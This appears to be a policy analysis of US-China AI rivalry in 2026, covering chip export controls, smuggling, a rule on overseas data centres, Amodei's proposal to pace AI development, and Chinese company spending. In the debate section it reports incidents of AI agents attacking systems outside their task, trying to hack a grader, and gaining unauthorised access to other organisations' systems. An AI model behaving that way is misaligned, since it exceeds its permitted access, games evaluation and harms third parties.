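On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through a website or app, and exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft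 shows that Beijing, like Washington, sees AI technology as something a government may need to withhold. It doesn't show how much China depends on imports, because it only governs exports.

Low sales contradict the first of the argument's three predictions. The second is harder to judge, because nobody can observe how many chips Huawei would have sold if Nvidia had sold more. The evidence against the third is the clearest, because Beijing interfered.

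### Why the chips did not sell

The belief that selling chips would keep China dependent may have been wrong. Scissors (2026), in *US-China*, says that Huang and others fail to grasp Xi's demonstrated intent to make China less dependent on the world. Lutnick and Sacks could have known this, because Xi had called for Chinese control of key technologies in 2018, and China's policy of building a complete chip industry went back to 2014. Sacks seemed to concede the point in December 2025, when he said in a television interview that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted "semiconductor independence".

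Beijing may instead have been bargaining. After Chinese companies turned down the H20, the United States offered a far better chip within months, which fits that explanation. But if Beijing was holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, it did not get them. Lutnick told senators in April 2026 that the United States was not selling those to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*. Bargaining could explain the timing of particular refusals, but not a decade of spending on domestic chips.

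A third possibility is that Chinese companies wanted the chips but their government did not want them to buy any. The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest strong demand, though applying for a licence takes little effort and some requests might never have become orders. Smuggling is better evidence of demand, since smugglers took legal risks. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

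Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server sent to China through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. China's figure for server imports from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for server exports to China. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price between $350,000 and $450,000, which suggests they were AI servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026, several times Nvidia's licensed sales.

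This third explanation fits the evidence best, and it is compatible with the first. Lutnick was largely right about what Chinese companies wanted but wrong about who would decide. Beijing may have been ambivalent. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026) summarises a commentary by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which argues that China wants Nvidia out eventually but needs its chips for now. That would explain the small batches of 2026, which could help the leading developers without taking many customers from Huawei.

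Mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do, might have helped US officials predict China's response. In 2022 Congress provided about $52 billion to build up American chipmaking, partly because it thought relying on Taiwan was dangerous. Officials who asked how Washington would treat a rival that openly hoped to addict American companies to its chips could have guessed that Beijing would resist depending on American ones.

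Mueller, like Graylin, blames American controls for pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers. The argument is stronger for 2022, when Nvidia dominated the Chinese market, than for 2025. Mueller says Beijing was already steering companies away from Nvidia by 2025. Loosening American rules would not stop a government from doing that.

The controls did, however, give Beijing a reason to distrust the offer. Washington had banned the H20 in April 2025 and restored it in July, so Chinese buyers had to expect that it might ban the chip again. Any policy of dependence faces this problem, because a supplier gains leverage only if buyers believe it might cut them off, and that belief discourages them from relying on it.

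### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres abroad, and on 16 November 2026 BIS moved to restrict this. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect three days later and made four main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too.
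- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.
- Foreign factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they are making for certain foreign designers falls outside the controls.
- The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is formally gone.

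Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that "significant" means a combined score above 12 million, on the same scale as the 2022 rule. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which stops a company from avoiding the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts.

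The rule uses "Super Intelligence" throughout to mean ordinary AI, because, as a footnote explains, an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with this one. The wording could mislead a reader looking for the race claim. In the rule's opening, BIS justifies the restrictions by warning that China and other countries could use American chips to train models for weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. These reasons are close to the ones it gave between 2022 and January 2025.

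The rule fits badly with the dependence argument. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers on American technology, renting chips to them works better than selling. A developer who rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia still writes for CUDA, and the United States can pressure the data centre to end the service, whereas it cannot take back a chip sold to Alibaba. Yet BIS limited renting without a licence to about 760 H200s, after approving 75,000 chips for Alibaba to use in China.

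Even so, the rule does not prove that the administration had changed its mind. It left the H200 policy in place, and BIS (2026) still described global adoption of American technology as an aim. BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for a rule from Lutnick's department and suggests that other officials had taken the lead.

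The rule also had more immediate motives. Reuters reported in *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the department was scrambling to look tough after being accused of ignoring smuggling. The rule came out as Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and Reuters noted that he often takes or threatens such action before their meetings.

Many of the accusations concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over whether some of the Nvidia chips it bought reached China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).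 House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether officials halted the inquiry. The Justice Department now leads the criminal investigation and has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian organisations to the Entity List.

The case matters for the dependence argument because Washington could not manage China's supply of American chips through licences while companies had other ways to get them. The new rule leaves at least one of those ways open. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

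The Chinese government called the new controls "economic coercion". The complaint fits the Heritage view that China still needs American computing power while it builds its own, though a government may object to any sanction.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how the computing power installed in the United States compares with all that Chinese firms can use, at home or by renting abroad, under two scenarios. In one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent from large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces the controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences.

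| American policy | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow access through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Suppose the dependence argument is right that access would keep Chinese chipmaking slow and strict controls would make it grow fast. On these figures, the American lead in 2030 would be about fivefold under either policy, and strict controls would still have given the larger lead in 2027. The case for access would then have to rest on something other than the size of the lead, such as revenue from Chinese customers or the power to cut them off. If access does not slow Chinese chipmaking, which Beijing's conduct since 2025 makes more likely, strict controls leave the United States further ahead in 2030 as well.

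## The 2026 debate over slowing AI development

In September 2026 the argument about China spread from chips to the pace of AI development itself. Thompson set out the reasoning he often heard when he talked to people about AI safety:

1. America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. America therefore cannot slow down.

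Thompson added that many people in the industry had defended America's AI strategy to him just after admitting that they were not experts on China. Their argument depends on the beliefs that falling behind China would be worse than the dangers of going fast, and that Beijing would refuse to slow down even if Washington did. It does not require Beijing to have a plan to reach AGI first, because if America stopped developing AI, Chinese companies could overtake it simply by improving their products.

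### What Amodei proposed

The immediate cause of the debate was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). It gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

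In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen (2026) notes that on 9 September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents support the first step of the argument, because they show capable systems acting outside the limits their developers intended. The forecast of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's own judgment, and someone who expects slower progress could accept his account of the incidents and still see less urgency.

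Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to check that they had. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that parts of this were legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to slow down could break antitrust law.
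- The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. By 2026 he believed that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent them on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

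*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply to Amodei, quotes his argument that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because beyond that point the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei expects those projects to take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If they avoided disaster, he thinks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

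Amodei therefore assumes that Chinese developers will keep up their pace, take less care and produce something the army can use. He does not assume that Beijing has a programme to build AGI. But "CCP-associated projects" is a loose phrase for companies whose founders often have different aims from the party's. Whether the army could use what these companies build depends on how much control the party would have over it.

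According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei's essay also called for Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. These requests follow from his argument that America can slow down only by as much as it leads, because each month added to the lead is then another month it can spend on safety. Rhodium Group describes similar reasoning among supporters of tighter controls, who think the United States can pace itself only if something slows China down in parallel. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic had hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is about as long as the year or two that Amodei wanted for alignment.

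### Slowing down within a lead

Amodei's limit contradicts the second step of the argument, because it implies that a country in front can slow down alone for a while. The time it can gain this way is equal to its lead. Suppose American models are six months ahead, American companies halve their pace, and Chinese companies carry on as before. The Chinese catch up after 12 months, during which the Americans make six months' worth of progress, so the Americans gain six months for safety work. If the Americans had stopped completely, the Chinese would have caught up after six months, and the gain would have been the same.

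This calculation assumes, probably wrongly, that Chinese progress is independent of American progress. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can build on American work on alignment and security. Some also depend on American models more directly, through distillation. If a slowdown in America also slows the Chinese, the lead lasts longer. If L is the lead and d is the share of any American slowdown that passes through to Chinese companies, the time gained is L/(1 − d). With a six-month lead, the time gained is six months if d is zero and 12 months if d is one half.

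Nobody has measured d. A commentary called *America First* proposes a similar measure, the share of each foreign release that depends on what American models have already shown in public. It suggests that coordination among American laboratories might be enough to slow the frontier and keep the lead, but calls this speculation. It also notes that companies could release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal research as much. That would give followers fewer models to copy, but it would do less about the danger that worried Amodei, which appeared during testing, when Claude got into other organisations' systems. And d would shrink as Chinese companies caught up, because a company at the frontier has nobody to follow.

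Estimates of the American lead over China are rough. Colin Kahl put it at about six months in late 2025, and Anthropic cited estimates of several months or more in May 2026. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found a performance gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. That percentage can't be converted into months, because a small difference in test scores can take a short or a long time to close. If the estimates in months are right, the United States could slow down by several weeks without China and still be ahead. It could not slow down by one or two years and stay ahead unless its lead grew or China agreed to slow down too. Hal Brands similarly writes in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that a country thinking of pausing or pacing needs to get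 serious about securing Chinese restraint.

### The replies in Washington

President Trump responded the day after the essay appeared, saying that the United States was leading China in AI, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that whoever wins the AI race "wins". He also said that the scenarios raised by "very negative forces" would not happen, though he favoured guardrails of some kind. He was disputing the dangers as well as appealing to the race with China. If he thinks the dangers are imaginary, he has no reason to slow down even if China does, so a different belief about China's strategy would probably not have changed his answer.

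The belief about China mattered more to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. He accepted that AI needed guardrails to keep it from running out of control, but said that Congress would not lead in regulating AI safety and that losing America's edge would be a national security threat. Two days later, according to Qi, he said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. Johnson's objection applies to a slowdown that lasts longer than America's lead, and he did not explain why a shorter one would be dangerous. The same is true of Leavy (2026), who took Trump's side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

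Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. His belief about the consequences of losing is the most extreme of the three. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Bessent had said it would be "all over" if China won, because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the country permanently subservient. Sheehan thinks the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but he doubts that superintelligence would give China such a decisive strategic advantage, and says that nuclear security specialists find the idea very hard to accept. If they are right, coming second would do less harm than Bessent thinks, and in the payoff example this makes restraint a better choice at any given probability that China races.

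Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's account of the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He wants to know which ability China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and whether the lead would survive American countermeasures. Those are fair questions, and Amodei's single example isn't enough to answer them. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories and trained units to build and use a fleet of drones. But China already has a great deal of manufacturing, so better software could be what its drones lack.

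Bauschard also thinks it is contradictory to fear that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey the Chinese government. Amodei had partly answered this by treating the two as separate outcomes. Either the Chinese projects lose control of their systems, or they keep control and China gains the military advantage. Bauschard also warns, as does *The Manhattan Trap*, that a very large American lead might prompt Beijing to attack before the advantage became lasting. This warning is harder to answer because a larger lead gives America more time for safety work but also gives Beijing more reason to act early.

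Other critics distrusted Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether an industry should police itself. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that preserve its lead. Yet Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies competed with Anthropic, responded favourably to the proposal.

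The administration later moved some way towards Amodei's first step. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, had recommended industry-wide measures similar to his embedded evaluators. Officials could therefore support outside checks while still talking about a race, which suggests that the China argument blocked limits on speed more than it blocked safety measures in general.

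### How Beijing read the essay

According to Stan, China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI", treating one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global governance of AI.

Experts quoted in Global Times developed the charge. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said Amodei admitted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation but still asked for restrictions to hold China back. Qi's article presented the calls to slow down and the calls to race as two versions of one plan to contain China. The industry analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that American officials wanted to preserve their country's hegemony and that American companies had become nervous about Chinese models. He predicted that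 no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhou Mi, of a research academy for international trade, in effect accused Americans of mirror-imaging, saying they always assume that other countries will treat them as they would treat others.

Chen reports a milder complaint from Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who thought fear of China was taking attention away from safety and long-term risks. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned of much the same effect in 2018.

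Much of the Chinese reading is accurate. Amodei asked for tighter chip controls, wanted to preserve the American lead, and agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. But the experts wrongly treated this shared aim as the whole explanation. Amodei's plan would also put outside evaluators inside Anthropic and limit the company's own pace, which containment alone would not easily explain. Trump and Johnson had also rejected the slowdown, so the two camps were not carrying out one policy. The error fits Heuer's observation that people tend to see a foreign country's actions as more centrally directed than they are. Americans make the same mistake when they treat every Chinese laboratory as an arm of the party.

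Global Times chooses whom to quote, so its articles are better evidence of what Beijing wants readers to hear than of what Chinese leaders believe. If officials do believe what the articles say, they will look for a hidden purpose in any limit Washington proposes and discount real warnings about loss of control, which would make a deal harder. Correcting the mistake would not be enough to produce a deal, because a Chinese official who took Amodei completely at his word would still see a plan in which America stayed ahead and China got no advanced chips.

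### What the two governments agreed

Less than two weeks after Guo's complaint, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On the eve of the visit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible. The visit's results were narrow. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

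| Subject | What happened | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| First dialogue on AI within the trade talks | Officials held it in September | China |
| Further AI dialogue | Agreed, with the next round due in November | China |
| Channel for AI-related incidents | Agreed in September | Both governments |
| Military crisis communications | Agreed in September to speed up the work | Both governments |
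| Calling AI "super intelligence" | Agreed in September | White House |
| People involved in military decisions that use AI | Agreed in November | Bessent |
| AI must develop under human control | Xi said so in September | Press reports |

The incident channel is the firmest of these. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed it, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes it in nearly the same terms as the White House. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, officials could use the channel to explain before anyone mistook the intrusion for an attack. But the published descriptions do not specify which incidents a government must report or how quickly, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called China's one-page statement light on details.

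The dialogue commits China and the US to talk. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) describes the September round as part of the trade negotiations, and Li (2026), in *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*, lists the arrangement for further talks alongside tariff cuts. Observers quoted by Li described export controls and advanced chips as "structural tensions" that the two sides still had to address. A deal on the pace of AI development would probably depend on those issues.

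The Shenzhen guardrail is less certain. Bessent announced it on American television, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives only his account. He described it once as requiring that people be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and once as an agreement by both sides that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. A drone that chose its own target in a small attack would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

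Xi's remark about human control was a statement of principle that does not oblige any Chinese company to act, but it shows that he was willing to express concern in public. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts the remark with Trump's repeated dismissal of the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

Chinese companies must meet domestic requirements, such as the testing and licensing that delayed Baidu's chatbot in 2023. But China's main generative AI measures, in force since August 2023, exempt systems not offered to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a much more powerful model for its own research without breaking the measures. Amodei wants to limit how fast companies improve their models, which these rules on public release do not do.

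This conduct doesn't settle whether China would slow down, since a government determined to reach AGI first could accept everything in the table. But Beijing has shown that it will accept small restraints when they apply to both sides, so it is an overstatement to say that it will never restrain itself. The prediction that it would reject a mutual slowdown also remains untested, because Trump himself opposed one in September and Beijing had no American offer to refuse.

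### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay and smaller-scale research would continue. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more powerful AI, which would slightly slow recursive self-improvement. The essay proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help.

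The announcement is slight evidence against Ma Jihua's prediction that no company would slow down. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The six weeks is how long Anthropic will wait to start one training run, while the two to three days is the expected change in when dangerous capabilities arrive from any company. Other laboratories can keep working during the delay, and Anthropic can continue its smaller experiments.

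| | Length | Share of a six-month American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | At least 6 weeks | About a quarter |
| Estimated delay to dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Between 1 and 2 per cent |

America keeps its lead as long as any American company is ahead, so the smaller figure is a better guide to what the country gives up. Six weeks would be a noticeable loss if Anthropic alone held the lead. Judged by the smaller figure, the delay hardly helps China. It also provides almost none of the one or two years that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. The six weeks will do more good than the estimate suggests only if Anthropic uses them to find safety methods that other companies adopt.

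A delay would have a larger effect if other companies matched it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Amodei hopes to encourage this by example. He calls this a "race to the top", in which companies copy a competitor's good practice because it attracts staff and customers. A company would give up fairly little by copying embedded evaluators but more by delaying, and each would prefer its competitors to delay first.

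### Trading chips for a slower pace

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) start from the premise that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States should therefore be ready to use its advantage in computing power to threaten to throttle Chinese AI development, most obviously through chip controls. It should trade that power for a mutual agreement on the pace of development.

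This changes the third step of Thompson's argument from a claim that China will not slow down to a claim that it will not slow down on bad terms. Beijing will agree only if agreeing is better for China than refusing. The threat makes refusing worse, and the offer to give up throttling makes agreeing better. Amodei's plan includes only the threat. In his November essay he still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", so China would slow down without getting more chips in return.

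The premise fits what Chinese officials have said and done. A government that has spent more than a decade trying to end its dependence on foreign chips is unlikely to sign away its chance of catching up. The premise does not require Beijing to be racing for AGI. A government interested mainly in adopting AI would also object to permanent inferiority, though it might lose less by slowing down at the frontier if it could keep using AI throughout its economy.

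The trade can work only if Beijing values what Washington is offering. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was building its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If they are that far behind, American computing power should remain valuable to Chinese companies for some time, and the scale of smuggling suggests the same. But the offer will lose value as Chinese factories improve, so Washington probably has more bargaining power now than it will later.

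Beijing also has to believe both the threat and the promise. After Washington's reversals on the H20, a Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that any concession would last. Washington, in turn, would worry that China might take the chips and break the agreement. Renting out computing power instead of selling chips would reduce that risk.

Each side would also need a way to check the other's pace. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help if both countries let them in, but Beijing might see foreign evaluators as spies, and American companies would fear the same of Chinese ones. Counting chips in large data centres would be less intrusive but would miss gains from better algorithms.

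## Testing the belief with company filings, investment and computing power

If China's government were concentrating resources on reaching AGI first, the effort should leave traces in company accounts, fund registrations and the way companies use their chips. Records up to late 2026 show Chinese technology companies spending far more on AI than a year earlier, mostly for commercial reasons, with little sign of a state-led race. But Chinese companies could not buy all the chips they wanted, which makes their low spending compared with American companies weaker evidence about intentions.

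### What a state-led race would leave behind

A government in a hurry would probably concentrate its money in a few laboratories and help them build very large training clusters, which are groups of chips that work together on one model. It might also order companies to work at a loss and move chips away from other uses. Each of these actions could have a more ordinary cause.

| Trace | Where to look | Another possible cause |
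|---|---|---|
| Money concentrated on a few laboratories | Fund registrations, prospectuses | Investors all like the same start-up |
| Very large training clusters | Procurement notices, earnings calls | A cloud company has many customers |
| State orders that override profit | Prospectuses, earnings calls | The state wants to protect its chipmakers |
| Chips moved from other uses | Cloud and chip-rental revenue | A company puts its own products first |

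AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which explains the assumptions behind a fictional scenario, suggests how large the traces of a national AI project might be. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent. In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 until a single national project has 10 per cent of the world's supply, whereas DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent. Every other user in China would have to share the remaining 5 per cent, and cloud customers would soon notice the shortage.

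Chinese cloud companies instead reported growth in the third quarter of 2026. Tencent's revenue from renting out AI chips rose more than 30 per cent from a year earlier, according to Zhidongxi's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers rose 64 per cent, according to Rao's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). Some of those customers were AI laboratories training models, but others were carmakers, banks and biotechnology companies. This growth would be unlikely if the government were taking chips from the big cloud companies for its own project.

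### Capital spending in China and the United States

Capital spending is money for things that last, such as data centres and the chips inside them. In early 2025 Alibaba pledged more than 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. According to Brookings, four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) announced plans for $650 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone. That is about 37 times Alibaba's yearly figure in total, and an average of about nine times as much per company.

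Both sides have since exceeded those figures. By October, the American companies planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies.

Alibaba told investors in late 2025 that it had spent about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over the previous four quarters, close to the yearly average it had pledged. It then spent nearly that yearly average in six months. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports capital spending of 67.7 billion yuan for the quarter, and the company spent another 50.5 billion in the next one.

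| Company | Period | Amount | At the same pace for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, pledge | Three years | 380 billion yuan | $17.5 billion |
| Alibaba, AI and cloud | Year to September 2025 | 120 billion yuan | About $17 billion |
| Alibaba, all capital spending | April to September 2026 | 118 billion yuan | About $35 billion |
| Tencent, all capital spending | January to September 2026 | 166 billion yuan | About $33 billion |
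| Four American companies, spent | 2024 | About $250 billion | About $250 billion |
| Four American companies, planned | 2026 | $720–740 billion | $720–740 billion |

Tencent's capital spending rose most sharply, from 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025 to 81.4 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026) reports that analysts had expected about 55 billion.

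In the third quarter of 2025, the four American companies spent about 18 times as much as Alibaba and Tencent together. A year later they spent about 11 times as much, $210 billion against just under $20 billion. The Chinese companies were catching up in proportion, but the gap in dollars had grown from about $108 billion to $190 billion. The ratio fell partly because Tencent's spending was unusually low in the earlier quarter and unusually high in the later one.

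These totals are only a rough guide to AI spending. Tencent's figure includes land, offices and intellectual property as well as data centres, and Amazon's includes warehouses. Higher spending also does not always buy more computing power. Alibaba attributed its increase in the June quarter partly to higher prices for chip components and the timing of its purchases. Part of the increase also went on ordinary processors to run AI agents, which suggests that the company was preparing to serve customers as well as train models.

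Even the date of spending can be misleading. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent recorded capital spending of 81.4 billion yuan and made capital spending payments of 65.1 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026). Zhidongxi calculates from Tencent's cash flow that the company also paid about 86 billion yuan in advance for computing power. An analyst who added these figures together could count the same chips twice, and some might not arrive for months.

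### Announced money

State programmes need the same care, since their headline sums are often upper limits on spending. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a programme worth 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, to support AI over five years. That would be $28 billion a year, more than Alibaba's pledge. ChinaTalk describes the programme as a mixture of equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. The borrower has to repay a data-centre loan, unlike a grant, and therefore needs customers.

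The programme also covers robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" (drones and similar aircraft). The bank's chairman named computing centres in eight national hubs as a priority, so much of the money could still go into large data centres. ChinaTalk's Skeptic contrasted the programme with the $100 billion a year that Stargate, an American data-centre venture, intended to spend. But that figure was also an announcement, so the comparison is little evidence of what either side has built.

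The third national chip fund has about $47 billion. Spread evenly over five years, that would be a little over $9 billion a year for the whole chip industry. The fund's choice of investments would be more informative than its size. Investment in factories for advanced AI chips and high-bandwidth memory would be more consistent with a race than investment in factories for the simpler chips in household appliances, but it would be equally consistent with the AI+ initiative.

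The projects labelled AGI were much smaller. The data centres with 1,024 AI chips that China's industry ministry wanted under its 通用人工智能 heading would each be about 1 per cent the size of the 100,000-chip clusters American companies were building at the time. According to ChinaTalk, an earlier AI "megaproject" had about $300 million, which the government divided among dozens of small research projects. Spreading money this widely is a poor way to build one very large model, though it is reasonable for supporting a field of science.

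### Annual reports and earnings calls

Company reports are most useful for showing how much a company spends, where the money comes from and what return it expects. Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) says that AI has improved its ad targeting and increased engagement with its games. It also says that profits from the core businesses can pay for more AI.

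Analysts learn more from earnings calls, where executives answer questions about the quarter's results. In November 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new data centres were mainly for launching AI businesses. The company expected its cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027 and then fall. Its new AI products, including an office agent and an assistant for the messaging service WeChat, had reduced operating profit by about 15 billion yuan in one quarter.

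Alibaba has also accepted heavy losses. Its laboratories and AI applications lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has told investors that spending on computing power should pay for itself within three years. In August the company raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares. Like American companies, it was betting its shareholders' money on future customers, and it did not need a state order to do so.

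Executives might describe a project as commercial even if officials had asked for it. Companies that sell shares in Hong Kong or New York would take a risk by inventing a business case, but they could easily leave out a private conversation with a minister. Earnings calls are therefore better evidence of what a company is doing than of how much the government influenced it.

Reports of the same call can also differ on an important detail. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) quotes Wu as saying that chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design unit, "are already capable of fully supporting" the training of very large models. Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that he expected them to be capable of this by the first quarter of 2027. An analyst who wanted to know whether Alibaba could train its best models without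 Nvidia would have to check the recording.

Other companies' accounts provide less direct evidence. Baidu has a search engine and a robotaxi service as well as AI models, so its total spending is weak evidence of what it spends on any one of them. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, reports its total capacity and capital spending, but outsiders cannot work out from those figures how many AI chips it makes for Huawei. They also need to know the size of each chip and the yield, which is the share of chips that work.

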